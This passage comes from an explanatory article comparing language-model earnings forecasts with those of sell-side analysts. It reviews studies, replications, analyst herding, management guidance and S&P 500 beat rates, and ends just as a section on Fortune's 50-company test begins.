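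The conversion has another weakness that those checks don't address. GPT-4 was asked to predict the direction of earnings, which is what the benchmark scored, but the analysts were forecasting an amount. An analyst might think a company has a 90% chance of earning $2.10 a share and a 10% chance of earning $1.00, and publish the average, $1.99. If the company earned $2.00 last year, the conversion counts that forecast as predicting a fall, even though the analyst thinks a rise is nine times as likely.

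### A neural network did as well

Kim and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with programs built for the task. The main one was a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, which used 59 financial ratios and other variables for each company. They trained a new network for each year on only the previous five years of data, so it could not learn from later data. Across the full sample, the network was right 60.45% of the time and GPT-4 60.31%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Logistic regression, an older statistical method, was right 52.94% of the time.

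Proponents find it remarkable that a general-purpose model with no special training on accounts matched a network built only for this task. The network's result also makes GPT-4's score more believable, because it shows that last year's accounts contain enough information to get about 60% of predictions right without any memory of what happened next. But it also means that beating the analysts in this test did not require a language model, since a fairly small network trained on public numbers did it too. The win therefore partly reflects how the researchers measured the analysts.

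GPT-4's predictions seem to have depended on its written analysis. A neural network trained on that text made forecasts that had a 94% correlation with GPT-4's own, and the passages about ratios mattered most. Combining the text with the financial data gave the highest accuracy in the study, 63.16%. In a historical simulation, a trading strategy that used the predictions to bet on some shares and against others earned over 12% a year more than its exposure to the market, to small companies and to cheap shares would explain. The simulation raises the same question about GPT-4's memory as the forecasts do.

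GPT-4 and the analysts made different mistakes. Both did worse on small companies, but the analysts' accuracy fell about half as much, and they did better than GPT-4 on companies that had made a loss or had volatile earnings. Kim and colleagues think the analysts' knowledge of the wider context helped them with these companies. GPT-4 added the most where analysts disagreed with one another, or where a company's characteristics suggested in advance that their forecasts would be biased. Both sets of predictions together explained more of the variation in outcomes than GPT-4's alone (an adjusted R-squared of 0.089 against 0.070). This supports the claim that analysts' forecasts leave out information a model can find, which is more modest than the claim that models can replace analysts.

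The pattern at small companies may be compatible with Raghu's explanation, even though that explanation puts the analysts' advantage at the very biggest companies. GPT-4 had only two pages of numbers, and a small company's accounts are the least informative without context. Samaya could read the news and the transcripts, which may supply much of that context and leave private research as the main thing it lacked. The Fortune test can't confirm this, because it included only big companies.

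### A failed replication

*The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (2024), a study of GPT as a stand-in for sell-side analysts, reports a failed attempt to reproduce the GPT-4 result. GPT was right 47.7% of the time when the researchers asked it for the direction of earnings. When they inferred the direction from its numerical forecasts of reported EPS, it was right 49.3% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. The analysts in the sample were right 71.1% of the time.

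The researchers attribute the difference to the sample, the period, the wording of the task and possible look-ahead bias in the original study. The analysts' score differs more between the two papers (about 18 points) than GPT's does (about 13). How far ahead the analysts were forecasting and which companies they covered could easily produce a gap of that size. So the result from Kim and colleagues, 60% for GPT-4 against 53% for analysts, applies to one set of companies and one early forecasting date, and it's a poor guide to how GPT-4 would have done elsewhere.

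Both papers tested models that are now old. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the "always up" rule by 8 to 11 points, while GPT-4 had earlier beaten it by about five. The comparison is loose because Li and colleagues used quarterly earnings, while GPT-4 was tested on annual ones. Still, the newer result makes it hard to argue that models have no skill at all in predicting direction, as the replication might otherwise suggest.

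### Independence from other forecasters

Proponents explain Samaya's wins partly by the pressures on analysts. The head of research at Zacks told Roberts that "there is safety in numbers" in forecasting. An analyst may have a strong view about a company's quarter, but will typically move the published forecast closer to those of other analysts. An analyst who is wrong alongside everyone else attracts little attention, while one who is wrong alone has to explain the error to clients. Roberts argues that a model faces no such peer pressure, and therefore finds the 40 wins unsurprising.

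An invented example shows how this could damage a consensus. The current consensus for a company is $2.00. New information arrives, and five analysts privately revise their estimates to $2.06, $2.10, $2.10, $2.16 and $2.18, an average of $2.12. None of them wants to stand out, so each publishes a figure halfway between the old consensus and the private estimate:

published forecast = ½ × private estimate + ½ × old consensus

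The new consensus is $2.06. If the company earns $2.12, the analysts collectively believed the right number but published one 6 cents too low. A model that forecasts anything between $2.06 and $2.18 will beat the consensus, even if its estimate is less accurate than what the analysts privately believed.

This only works when some analysts stick to old figures or follow someone who is mistaken. If the same five had moved halfway toward the average of their current private estimates, their forecasts would have bunched together, but the mean would still have been $2.12. So evidence that analysts herd, like the remark from Zacks, is not enough to show that the consensus is inaccurate.

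Wang and colleagues' results lend some support to the idea that independence helps. Anchoring made their models less accurate but raised the share of forecasts inside the analysts' range from 41% to nearly 60%. Anchored models beat the best individual analyst 7.4 percentage points less often, though their record against the median analyst barely changed. Like the analysts in the example, the models made forecasts that looked more reasonable but were less accurate when they stayed close to the group.

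But even the strongest models in the direct version beat the median analyst only 40% to 43% of the time, while a model with no advantage would be expected to win about half. Proponents can reply that the direct prompt also contained the analysts' figures, so none of these forecasts were independent, and that Wang and colleagues tested reported EPS, which is harder to predict from a company's underlying business. Both points are fair, but they explain why the models lost without showing that models can beat analysts.

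### No calls from management

Roberts also notes that companies nudge analysts toward low targets. Analysts want executives to take their calls and answer questions, which gives them some reason to accept a cautious account of the quarter. A model doesn't depend on this access, so Roberts suggests that "friendly phone calls" and gloomy briefings can't influence it.

Language models don't have private conversations with executives, but they do read the cautious guidance that executives give in press releases and on earnings calls. If a company forecasts EPS of $1.00 and usually earns $1.08, a model that takes the guidance at face value will be as wrong as an analyst who does the same. A model's advantage comes from being able to compare the company's past guidance with its results and correct for the difference. Analysts can make the same correction, but the argument is that they have reasons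 not to publish the result.

Kim and colleagues cite earlier research that found other weaknesses in analysts' work, including technical errors in valuing companies and overreaction to recent events. A model can follow the same steps for every company, which should reduce some of these problems. But models make mistakes too, as in the Apple worksheet, where the headline figure didn't follow from the worksheet's own arithmetic.

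### Reading everything

An analyst usually covers a limited group of companies in one industry. A model can read the filings of a company and of its customers, suppliers and competitors, and do so for every company in the market in the days before results. For UPS, it might look for signs of parcel volumes in large retailers' accounts and of labor costs in other carriers' accounts. Samaya forecast companies in ten sectors within two weeks, while the consensus for each company came from specialists. The model also makes each forecast from scratch with the latest material, so none of its figures are stale.

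Investing provides striking evidence for the value of reading widely. Stanford's business school describes an "AI analyst", built by Ed deHaan, Suzie Noh, Chanseok Lee and Miao Liu, that used only public information. The researchers had it readjust mutual fund managers' portfolios from 1990 to 2020. The managers had earned an average of $2.8 million a quarter above their benchmarks. The readjusted portfolios earned $17.1 million a quarter on top of that, and the system outperformed 93% of the managers. The researchers doubted the figures and looked for a mistake but found none.

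If the result is right, public documents contain a lot of useful information that professionals have missed despite having every incentive to use it. That information may not improve earnings forecasts, because a portfolio can gain from identifying underpriced shares without estimating next quarter's EPS. The test was also a simulation of past decades, in which the trades had no effect on prices and no other fund was running the same system.

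Samaya advertises AI agents that combine a client's own research with filings, transcripts and licensed financial data, and it markets them to both the buy side and the sell side. One suggested use is testing a "non-consensus view". Some of the analysts who contribute to the consensus may therefore be using the same kind of system, which complicates any comparison between models and analysts. If an analyst prepares a forecast with an AI agent and publishes it under a bank's name, it would presumably count toward the consensus, even under S&P Global's rule against computer-generated forecasts. As more analysts work this way, the consensus should reflect whatever the models find in public documents, and a lead like Samaya's would shrink unless it comes mainly from analysts' reluctance to publish what they think.

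## The case that analysts keep an advantage

Researchers compared analysts with forecasting formulas long before language models existed, and at first the analysts were more accurate. *The Superiority of Analyst Forecasts as Measures of Expectations* (Brown and Rozeff, 1978) found that forecasts from the Value Line Investment Survey, a research service for investors, were more accurate than those of statistical models that extrapolated each company's past quarterly earnings. Value Line's analysts had the same past earnings data that the models used, and they also knew about strikes, price rises and new products.

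Bradshaw, Drake, Myers and Myers (2012) found limits to analysts' advantage in *A Re-examination of Analysts' Superiority over Time-Series Forecasts of Annual Earnings*. They compared analysts' forecasts with a "random walk" forecast, which assumes that EPS will be the same as last year. The random walk was more accurate at longer horizons, for small or young companies, and when analysts forecast a fall or a large change in EPS. Two and three years ahead, the most accurate method was a simple extrapolation of the analysts' first-year forecast, which beat their own forecasts for those later years.

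Studies using machine learning found much the same. *Noise in Expectations* (de Silva and Thesmar, 2024) found that analysts beat statistical forecasts in the short run but lost to them in the long run. *Man vs. Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2020) found that analysts were too optimistic on average, and more so the further ahead they looked.

### Why the date of the forecast matters

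An invented company earned $1.00 a share in each quarter of last year, or $4.00 in all. In February, analysts forecast $4.40 for this year, while the random-walk forecast is $4.00. The company earns $4.10, so the analysts miss by 30 cents and the random walk misses by 10.

By November the company has reported $3.05 for the first three quarters, so analysts have only the fourth left to forecast. They expect $1.03, which makes $4.08 for the year, and miss by 2 cents. The formula still gives $4.00, which is now the less accurate forecast. But most of the analysts' improvement came from adding up published results, which a program can do too. If the formula uses the three reported quarters and repeats last year's $1.00 for the fourth, it gives $4.05 and misses by 5 cents. The analysts' real advantage in November is the 3-cent difference between those errors, and a test that gives the program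 older information than the analysts have will exaggerate it.

Kim and colleagues reported that GPT-4 beat analysts when forecasting almost a year ahead, where past evidence suggests analysts are weakest. The Fortune test covered the last days before each announcement, so Samaya's 40 wins are more surprising and harder to reconcile with an analyst advantage. However, Samaya had access to news, which the older statistical models did not.

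### Thirteen models and 45,964 filings

In the largest comparison of language models and analysts on quarterly EPS, by Wang and colleagues, the models mostly did worse than the analysts. US companies file a Form 10-Q report after each of the first three quarters of their financial year. In its Management's Discussion and Analysis section, executives explain the results in prose. Wang and colleagues collected 45,964 of these filings from 2001 to 2024 and had 13 models forecast the next quarter's reported EPS.

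Eight of the models were general-purpose, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family, and five had extra training in finance. All were open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training, a rough measure of its size). None was a frontier model, meaning one of the strongest available.

For the forecasts, each model got three things:

1. The discussion section, with a median length of about 6,500 words. If it ran past 12,000 words, the researchers cut the middle and kept the last 2,000 words.
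2. A list of ranks, which placed the company among others that filed on the same day by revenue, profit, debt, cash and similar measures, and by how much each had changed in a year.
3. A summary of the analysts' forecasts made before the filing.

This set-up gave the models an advantage: they had the new filing, which came out after the analysts made their forecasts. The advantage may be small, because companies usually announce their results in a press release by the time they file the 10-Q, and some analysts may already have updated their forecasts. The models could also have remembered some results, since the filings go back to 2001. However, the ranks contained no dollar amounts, and the models had no transcripts, news or web search.

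Each model made both direct and anchored forecasts.

| | Direct | Anchored |
|---|---|---|
| Average percentile among the analysts' forecasts | 43.4 | 54.3 |
| Lowest and highest model on that measure | 36.6 to 49.3 | 29.5 to 75.3 |
| Forecasts inside the analysts' range | 41.1% | 59.5% |

The percentile of 43.4 measures how optimistic the forecasts were, not how accurate they were. A model that forecasts far too low for some companies and far too high for others will average near the middle. That is roughly what happened, as 35.0% of the direct forecasts were below every analyst's and 23.9% were above.

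Even the strongest models beat the median analyst at most 43% of the time with direct forecasts. Only one model did so more than half the time with anchored forecasts. It was a finance-trained version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters, which beat the median analyst 52.5% of the time. The models would probably have done even worse against the consensus, which is usually harder to beat than the median analyst.

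The strongest models lose to the median analyst but beat even the best analyst on 22% to 25% of filings, probably because analysts' forecasts are often close together. When the actual result falls outside the analysts' range, any forecast that missed the range in the right direction can beat all of them. Models whose forecasts were outside the range more than half the time would get some of these wins by luck, and they lost a good part of them when anchoring pulled their forecasts back toward the group.

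Anchoring also increased the average error by 10.8. Wang and colleagues give no unit, but cents seem more likely than dollars because they limited every adjustment to $3 in either direction. The increase is odd, since a model that always answered "no change" would have reproduced the consensus, and the prompt told the models to keep adjustments near zero unless the filing gave strong evidence. Some models evidently adjusted too much. The model whose forecasts averaged the 75th percentile must have revised upward far more often than downward.

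The models did find some useful information in the filings. In a second task, they scored each filing to predict how well the company's shares would do against the market. Using only the discussion section, all 13 models produced rankings that correlated positively with the shares' performance that day. Over 2013 to 2024, the average correlation for Qwen3-32B was 0.10, compared with about 0.07 for two statistical models trained on past share returns. Hiding company names and dates reduced Qwen3-32B's correlation only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.072 across the whole sample, so it was not relying mainly on recognising companies. The researchers ran that check on share returns, not on EPS.

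These models could tell good filings from bad ones, but they were not accurate enough on the amount to beat analysts who had not yet seen the filing. It is unclear how much of this applies to current models. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's EPS errors were 17% to 26% smaller than those of Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than twice the size of any model in the 10-Q study. An improvement like that might raise a 43% win rate above half, but these results don't show whether it would.

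### Information that isn't in any document

Supporters of analysts argue that reading filings isn't enough because analysts also have what researchers call soft information, which no filing contains. Analysts talk to executives at conferences and on visits. They also do industry checks, calling suppliers, dealers and customers to ask how business is going. An analyst covering UPS might ask a dozen large shippers how many parcels they sent in September, and would have a rough idea of the quarter weeks before UPS published its results.

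Since 2000, a US rule called Regulation Fair Disclosure has barred companies from giving analysts important information before the public has it. Analysts usually get context from private meetings, such as which of several problems the executives keep bringing up.

In the preliminary draft *The Human Edge Beyond Algorithms*, Ye (2025) tried to measure how much this knowledge helps. Ye used more than 20 million analyst forecasts from 47 countries and compared ordinary times with more than 200 macroeconomic shocks, such as recessions, debt crises and the Covid-19 pandemic. Machine-learning programs first used public data, including over 200 accounting and market variables, to predict both companies' actual earnings and analysts' forecasts. This showed how much of each analyst's forecast a program could have reproduced. Ye then divided the rest into soft information that improves the forecast,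 bias that consistently pushes it in one direction, and random noise.

In simplified form, analysts have the smaller average squared error when

soft information² > bias² + noise²

where each term is the typical size of that part in cents. Suppose soft information corrects errors of about 10 cents, bias costs analysts 4 cents and noise 6 cents. Then 100 is more than 16 + 36 = 52, and the analyst wins. If the soft information is worth only 6 cents, 36 is less than 52 and the program wins, even though the analyst has become no more careless. A consensus is in a better position than a single analyst. Averaging ten analysts whose random errors are independent cuts the noise term from 36 to 3.6, so the total on the right is 19.6 and the consensus still wins. Averaging does nothing about a bias that the analysts share.

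Ye found that analysts clearly beat the programs at short horizons when a shock had just begun. Programs learn from past relationships between variables, and those relationships are least reliable when the economy has just changed. Early in the pandemic, analysts expected a quick recovery and were more accurate than the programs. As the pandemic went on, analysts became pessimistic, their forecasts became noisier, and the programs became more accurate than they were. Soft information was worth more in emerging markets, where companies publish less, but bias and noise also grew faster there during a shock.

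This supports a narrower claim than "analysts beat AI". Ye's programs worked mainly from tables of numbers, and the study used language models only to turn text into extra inputs for those programs. Ye also defines soft information broadly, including nuances of regulation and public data that is hard to get in smaller countries, as well as truly private knowledge. A language model that searches the web in many languages could find some of this information. Only the private knowledge is out of its reach, and Ye's figures don't separate that from the rest.

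Industry checks also give analysts only a partial advantage. An AI company can buy some of this information, such as card-spending data and dealer surveys, but it would find it harder to get what a supplier tells an analyst they trust.

Ye's results suggest that analysts should find it hardest to stay ahead in countries with plentiful public data and when nothing fundamental has just changed. Fortune's 50 large US companies fit the first condition well. A test of small companies in emerging markets during the first month of a currency crisis might give very different results, but Samaya has not published one.

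### Whether talking to management helps

Analysts' contact with companies can also mislead them. Ye cites many studies that found analysts too optimistic, and the reasons given include wanting to keep access to management, win trading commissions and advance their careers. In less transparent markets, Ye found that analysts' forecasts were too low. Forecasts also tend to be too low just before a US company reports, partly because companies guide them down. Analysts can therefore be too optimistic about a company's earnings a year ahead and too pessimistic the day before it reports.

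One way to measure the influence of executives is to change what they say. Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, did this by simulation, using 35,203 transcripts of the calls that accompany US companies' annual results. The work went in three steps:

1. Train programs to predict, from the words of a call, what analysts would then forecast, and separately what the company would go on to earn.
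2. Have a language model rewrite the executives' prepared remarks so that they sounded, for example, more optimistic or more uncertain, without changing any numbers.
3. Feed the rewritten remarks to the programs and see how much each prediction moved.

Rewriting speeches to express more uncertainty lowered a program's prediction of actual earnings by 0.41% of the share price, or 41 cents on a $100 share, but lowered its prediction of analysts' forecasts by only 0.09%, or 9 cents. Making the speeches more optimistic raised the predicted forecasts by 35 cents and the predicted earnings by 26 cents. Analysts seem to react too little to warnings and a little too much to optimism. These figures are the program's estimates of how analysts would react, since no analyst heard the rewritten speeches, and they concern forecasts one to three years ahead.

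Matera also found that the language of the calls improved predictions of actual earnings, even for a program that already had more than 300 numerical characteristics of each company. What executives say therefore helps forecast earnings, but the calls are public, and a model can read every one of them. If the transcripts contain most of the useful part of what executives say, private access adds less information than analysts' supporters think and may add just as much bias.

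Language models can also be swayed by tone. *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* tested six small models on invented earnings announcements that stated actual EPS, the consensus and some commentary labeled as pure opinion. The models had to predict whether the shares would beat the market the next day. Five of the six responded more to the tone of the commentary than to whether earnings had beaten the consensus. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, changing the commentary from gloomy to upbeat raised its score for a good outcome by 45 percentage points, while changing a miss into a beat raised it by about 7. The exception was the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, where tone added 10 points and a beat added 87, which suggests that this may be mostly a weakness of very small models. When the researchers asked directly whether EPS had beaten the consensus, four of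 the six models were right only 51% to 64% of the time.

Contact with management seems most valuable when public information is scarce or has just gone out of date. It adds less for a large US company in a normal quarter, and the known biases still apply. Raghu explains Samaya's losses differently, arguing that private research makes the consensus harder to beat at the very biggest companies. That may still be right, because private research includes much more than talks with management. Banks use several specialists and expensive data to cover companies like Amazon, which could help even if the executives told them nothing.

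### Whether a language model is the right tool

Another explanation for why language models struggle against analysts is that much of earnings forecasting depends on numbers in tables. In *Grounding Long Financial Text with Semantically-Enriched Tables via Multimodal Learning* (2026), a program that predicted the direction of next year's earnings from financial figures alone was right 65.5% of the time, compared with 57.3% for one that used only the text of filings.

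Accuracy can be misleading when earnings rise more often than they fall, so the researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen company whose earnings rose than to one whose earnings fell. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect program gets 1. Programs got 0.70 using only the figures and 0.59 using only the text. Simply combining the two did worse than using the figures alone. The text helped most when the program used the figures as its base and drew on the text selectively.

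Those programs converted text into numbers and didn't reason about it as a chatbot would. But giving a language model the tables has not worked well either. *Staged Continual Adaptation of Multimodal Foundation Models for Japanese Financial Documents* (2026) tested how well language models could predict the direction of earnings from Japanese companies' accounts, given as text. GPT-5 got an AUC of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. DeepSeek-R1 got 0.46, Llama-3.3-70B got 0.41 and a Japanese model with 8 billion parameters got 0.49. The researchers drew no conclusions from scores this close to chance. The scores also can't be compared with the 0.70 above, because the companies and years differ.

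The weakness extends beyond finance. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) studies how language models predict a missing value from a table of examples in the prompt. Tabular foundation models, which are built for this task and trained on tables rather than text, do much better. The strongest of them now also beat gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small if-then rules and were the best method for tables for two decades. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (November 2026) introduced a tabular foundation model that ranks first on eight benchmarks. Its largest version has 214 million parameters, about a 150th the size of the biggest model in the 10-Q study.

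A language model can become good at working with tables with enough training. *VRLLM* (2026) describes one trained on billions of transaction records written out as text, which beat every other individual model on the researchers' task. But that was a single private task, and few earnings forecasters have billions of examples. If 4,000 companies reported every quarter for 50 years, they would produce only 800,000 results.

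A language model is therefore probably unnecessary for predicting from last year's accounts whether profits will rise. The earlier result that a small neural network matched GPT-4 also suggests this.

In the last days before an announcement, the news that matters is often not in any table yet. A program could not learn from UPS's 2025 accounts how quickly the company would close buildings as it gave up Amazon's parcels. A language model can read about the closures and estimate their effect on costs. A sensible system might use a language model to turn documents into numbers and a tabular model to make the forecast, which is close to how Ye used language models.

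Useful numbers are hard to extract from news. *Predicting Earnings Surprises from Financial News* (Thie, 2026), a master's thesis, covers 70,133 quarterly results of S&P 500 companies from 2000 to 2024. It measured the tone of news about each company with a dictionary of positive and negative words and with a model from Mistral. Neither measure significantly improved predictions of earnings surprises. The best combination of programs used no news and explained 5.5% of the variation in surprises. A single tone score discards nearly everything in an article, so these results are weak evidence about a model that reads the article and updates a forecast.

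The 5.5% is still a useful measure of how much information the consensus misses. If surprises and predictions both followed a bell curve centered on zero, a program that explained 5.5% of the variation in surprises would correctly predict whether earnings land above or below the consensus about 58% of the time. Samaya was closer than the consensus for 80% of companies. Unless that was luck, Samaya either found far more information than these programs did or benefited a good deal because surprises are not centered on zero.

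## The case that the consensus is a low bar

In an average quarter of the past five years, 78% of S&P 500 companies reported EPS above the consensus (Butters, 2026, *Market Is Punishing Negative EPS Surprises More Than Average for Q1*). If analysts were too high as often as they were too low, the figure would be about 50%. Critics of the consensus argue that a forecaster who knows nothing about a company can often beat the analysts by forecasting slightly higher than they do. On that view, an 80% win rate against the consensus is much less impressive than it sounds.

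### How companies lower the target

Fortune described the practice in a 1997 story, retold by Roberts, about what it called the Earnings Game. After Microsoft's Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer gave analysts a gloomy presentation in the mid-1990s, they ran into Rick Sherlund, an analyst at Goldman Sachs. Sherlund congratulated them on having "scared the hell out of people", and Gates and Ballmer high-fived. Seven companies at the top of Fortune's 1997 Most Admired list, including Microsoft, Coca-Cola and Intel, had each met or beaten the consensus in at least 16 of the previous 20 quarters.

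The game works because managers know more about the quarter than analysts do, so they can guide analysts to a figure they expect to beat. Managers could also beat the forecast by managing earnings, for example by delaying spending until the next quarter. Teoh, Chang and Zhang (2009) cite earlier research that found guiding forecasts is more common. They also consider managers who guide analysts up and then miss on purpose. A company about to buy back its own shares might do this to lower the price it pays.

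Over the past five years, an average of 62 S&P 500 companies a quarter issued EPS guidance below the consensus and 44 above it, according to Butters, as the critics would expect. This is weak evidence that companies deliberately lower analysts' expectations, since honest guidance would also come in low if analysts had started too high. Only about a fifth of the index gives quarterly guidance, so companies would have to do most of the lowering through annual guidance, earnings calls and investor relations staff.

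### The walk-down

The fall in forecasts from too high to beatable is known as the walk-down. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) examines it using I/B/E/S forecasts from the mid-1980s to 2001. Early in a quarter or a year, analysts' forecasts were too high on average, and analysts cut them as the announcement approached. In the 1980s the cuts made the forecasts less optimistic, but by the mid to late 1990s the typical final forecast was below reported earnings.

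Richardson and colleagues connect the change with executive pay. By 1994, stock options made up almost half of chief executives' compensation. A 1991 rule change let executives exercise options and sell the shares immediately. By 1997, 80% of companies had also banned insiders from trading in the weeks before results. Executives who wanted to sell therefore mostly had to do so just after an announcement, when beating the consensus would help the share price and missing it would hurt.

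If that explanation is right, the walk-down should be strongest where insiders are about to sell, and it was. At an average company, the final forecast had a 66% chance of being too low if insiders were net sellers after the results, and a 54% chance if they were not. The chance that forecasts went from too high early in the quarter to too low at the end was 27% with net selling and 21% without it.

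These gaps are modest and leave most of the pattern unexplained. Richardson and colleagues could not observe what managers told analysts, so they inferred it from the trades that followed. A company that is doing unexpectedly well might both beat its forecasts and see its executives sell at a high price, even if no one guided the analysts. Richardson and colleagues controlled for other differences between companies and concluded that alternative explanations could not account for all their results. Nearly all of their data predates Regulation Fair Disclosure, which restricted private hints to analysts. Beat rates have stayed high under the rule, so private hints can't fully explain them.

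### Why analysts go along with it

Analysts have their own reasons to accept a low target. Feng and McVay (2010) found that analysts who wanted to please management gave company guidance more weight than its credibility and usefulness justified when revising their short-term forecasts. They did so particularly before share sales and other deals that could bring work to their banks. Their forecasts were less accurate as a result, but on average their banks later won the business of selling the company's new shares.

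An analyst who keeps the EPS forecast low still has to tell paying clients about good news. According to Washington University in St. Louis, researchers there found that analysts put it in the text of their reports and in their target prices for the shares, which leaves the forecast easy to beat. Kaplan, one of the researchers, said that people who see only the forecasts "end up with skewed information". That includes anyone comparing a model with the consensus. Some of what analysts think is in reports that Samaya mostly didn't have. A model that read them might learn when an analyst's forecast is lower than the analyst's opinion, though Raghu worries that it would also learn to conform.

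The "safety in numbers" that the head of research at Zacks described to Roberts also lowers the consensus when analysts cluster around the company's own figure. Suppose a company guides to $1.00 and will earn $1.08. Three analysts publish $1.00, and two others correctly estimate $1.08. If those two publish their estimate, the mean is $1.032. If each of them moves halfway toward the group and publishes $1.04, the mean is $1.016, and the earnings surprise grows from 4.8 cents to 6.4 cents.

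Old forecasts that stay in the average have a less predictable effect. Forecasts usually fall during a quarter, so one that an analyst hasn't updated is usually too high, which works against the critics' argument. When forecasts are rising, an old forecast pulls the consensus down. If one Chevron analyst in ten had stayed at the March forecast of $2.59 while the others averaged $5.09 in July, the mean would have been $4.84, and any forecaster who ignored the old number would have had a 25-cent advantage over the consensus.

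A high beat rate doesn't by itself show that forecasts are biased, though. An analyst who averages a likely good result with an unlikely mishap makes a fair forecast that the company will usually beat. If this explained everything, the rare large misses would cancel out the many small beats. But total earnings have averaged about 7.5% above the forecasts over the past five years, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026), so the forecasts have been too low.

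### Too high a year ahead, too low on the day

The direction of the bias depends on how far ahead analysts are forecasting. A 1998 Business Week article quoted by Richardson and colleagues reported that quarterly forecasts for the S&P 500 tended to start 5% to 8% above actual earnings. By the day of the announcement, forecasts for the same companies tended to be too low. The old studies of forecasting formulas also found that analysts were too optimistic one, two and three years ahead.

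More recent data suggests that the switch now happens earlier. The figures from Butters for how much forecasts fall during a quarter are averages over the past 5, 10, 15 and 20 years. They are 2.0%, 2.7%, 3.3% and 4.2%, and from them it is possible to work out the average for each separate five-year stretch:

| Period before mid-2026 | Average fall during the quarter |
|---|---|
| 16 to 20 years | 6.9% |
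| 11 to 15 years | 4.5% |
| 6 to 10 years | 3.4% |
| Latest 5 years | 2.0% |

The financial crisis inflates the figure for the oldest period, but the falls have kept getting smaller since. If forecasts fall by 2% during a quarter and earnings then come in 7.5% above them, the original forecasts were about 5% too low. This calculation is rough, because FactSet builds the two figures differently and a few giant companies weigh heavily in the totals. Still, it suggests that for the index as a whole, analysts have recently been too cautious even before a quarter starts.

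The quarters of 2026 hardly fit the walk-down. Forecasts for the second quarter rose during the quarter, and Butters (2026) reports in *Analysts Increasing EPS Estimates for S&P 500 Companies For 2nd Straight Quarter* that forecasts for the third quarter rose by 1.2% in July and August. More companies guided above the consensus than below it in both quarters, by 63 to 48 in the second and 70 to 41 in the third. Most companies still beat the consensus. Since these forecasts had not been walked down, analysts' slow reactions to good news probably explain the 2026 beats better than companies talking forecasts down.

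Forecasts for a whole year ahead can also be too low. At the end of 2023, analysts' forecasts implied S&P 500 EPS of $244.46 for 2024, close to the actual result of a little over $243. The forecast for 2026 was $309.22 in early December 2025 (Butters, 2025, *Are Industry Analysts Overestimating S&P 500 EPS For 2026?*), but it had risen to $340.52 by the end of June 2026. Over decades, analysts have tended to be too optimistic a year ahead, but an AI boom and rising oil prices can outweigh that tendency.

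The low-bar argument can therefore explain wins in the last days before an announcement, like Samaya's, much better than GPT-4's wins almost a year ahead. That far ahead, a forecaster who simply predicted higher earnings than the analysts would normally have done worse than they did.

### Beat rates for profit and revenue

Beat rates for recent quarters come mostly from FactSet. In *S&P 500 Q3 Earnings On Track For +28.9% Growth*, Prior (2026) covers the 454 companies that had reported third-quarter 2026 earnings by November 13, but does not name the data firm.

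| Quarter | Companies reported | Beat on EPS | Beat on revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 99% | 83% | 76% | Butters |
| Q4 2025 | 74% | 74% | 73% | Butters |
| Q1 2026 | 94% | 84% | 81% | Butters |
| Q2 2026 | 99% | 87% | 77% | Butters |
| Q3 2026 | 91% | 82% | 75% | Prior |

FactSet's own EPS beat rate for the third quarter of 2026 was 84%, with 88% of companies reported. The fourth-quarter 2025 row is the least final because a quarter of the index had yet to report. Early-season revenue figures can change a lot. On October 23, 2026, when 24% of companies had reported, only 66% of those had beaten revenue estimates, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 EPS Beats Outnumber Revenue Beats as Earnings Upside Stays Modest* (2026).

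Companies have beaten revenue estimates much more often in these five quarters than the roughly 60% that Insider Monkey gave as typical, so revenue is an easier target for the critics' rule than it used to be. Beat rates also vary by sector. In August, when 85% of companies were beating on EPS, the rate was 98% in health care, 93% in technology and 88% in financials, according to Dhillon, so the other sectors must have averaged well below 85%.

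The size of the beats can change even when the beat rate does not. The beat rate was 84% in both the first and third quarters of 2026, but total earnings were 18.2% above the forecasts in the first and only 2.7% above in the third. MarketWatch calls the third-quarter margin the smallest since late 2022. Citigroup strategists described the smaller beats as a "new normal" in MarketWatch's *Profit surprises are normalizing* (2026).

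### A rule that knows nothing about any company

The shifted consensus turns the critics' argument into a forecast. Call the amount it adds d, and let s be the surprise. The consensus is wrong by |s| and the shifted forecast by |s − d|, so the shifted forecast is closer when

|s − d| < |s|

Squaring both sides gets rid of the absolute values:

s² − 2sd + d² < s²

Taking s² from both sides leaves d² < 2sd. As d is positive, dividing by 2d gives

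s > d/2

The shifted forecast is closer than the consensus whenever the surprise is more than half the shift, d, so its win rate is the share of companies whose surprise is larger than d/2. With a shift of 10 cents, a company has to beat the consensus by more than 5 cents for the rule to win, and with a shift of 1 cent, by more than half a cent. As d shrinks toward zero, the win rate approaches the beat rate, because nearly every beat counts as a win. The rule always loses when earnings exactly match the consensus.

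An invented example with ten companies illustrates how this affects the scores. Their earnings surprises are −6, −2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 15 cents, so eight beat the consensus. The absolute consensus errors add up to 52 cents.

| Amount added (cents) | Wins against the consensus | Total error (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 of 10 | 51.4 |
| 1 | 8 of 10 | 46 |
| 3 | 7 of 10 | 40 |
| 10 | 3 of 10 | 74 |

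Adding a tenth of a cent to the consensus wins 80% of the time but makes the forecasts only about 1% more accurate, which is too little to be useful. Adding 3 cents, close to the median surprise in the list, cuts the total error by almost a quarter but wins less often. A forecaster who cares only about the win rate should therefore stay barely above the consensus, even though going further would be more accurate. A system that Samaya's clients would want to pay for should put accuracy first.

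The amount to add has to be estimated from past quarters, which can be misleading. Total earnings were 18.2% above the forecasts in the first quarter of 2026, but adding 18.2% to every forecast for the third quarter would have been less accurate than the analysts wherever a company beat its forecast by less than 9.1%. The average beat was 2.7%. A rule that adds a very small amount avoids this problem, but it gets its high win rate with forecasts that barely differ from the analysts' own.

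### Fortune's 50 companies

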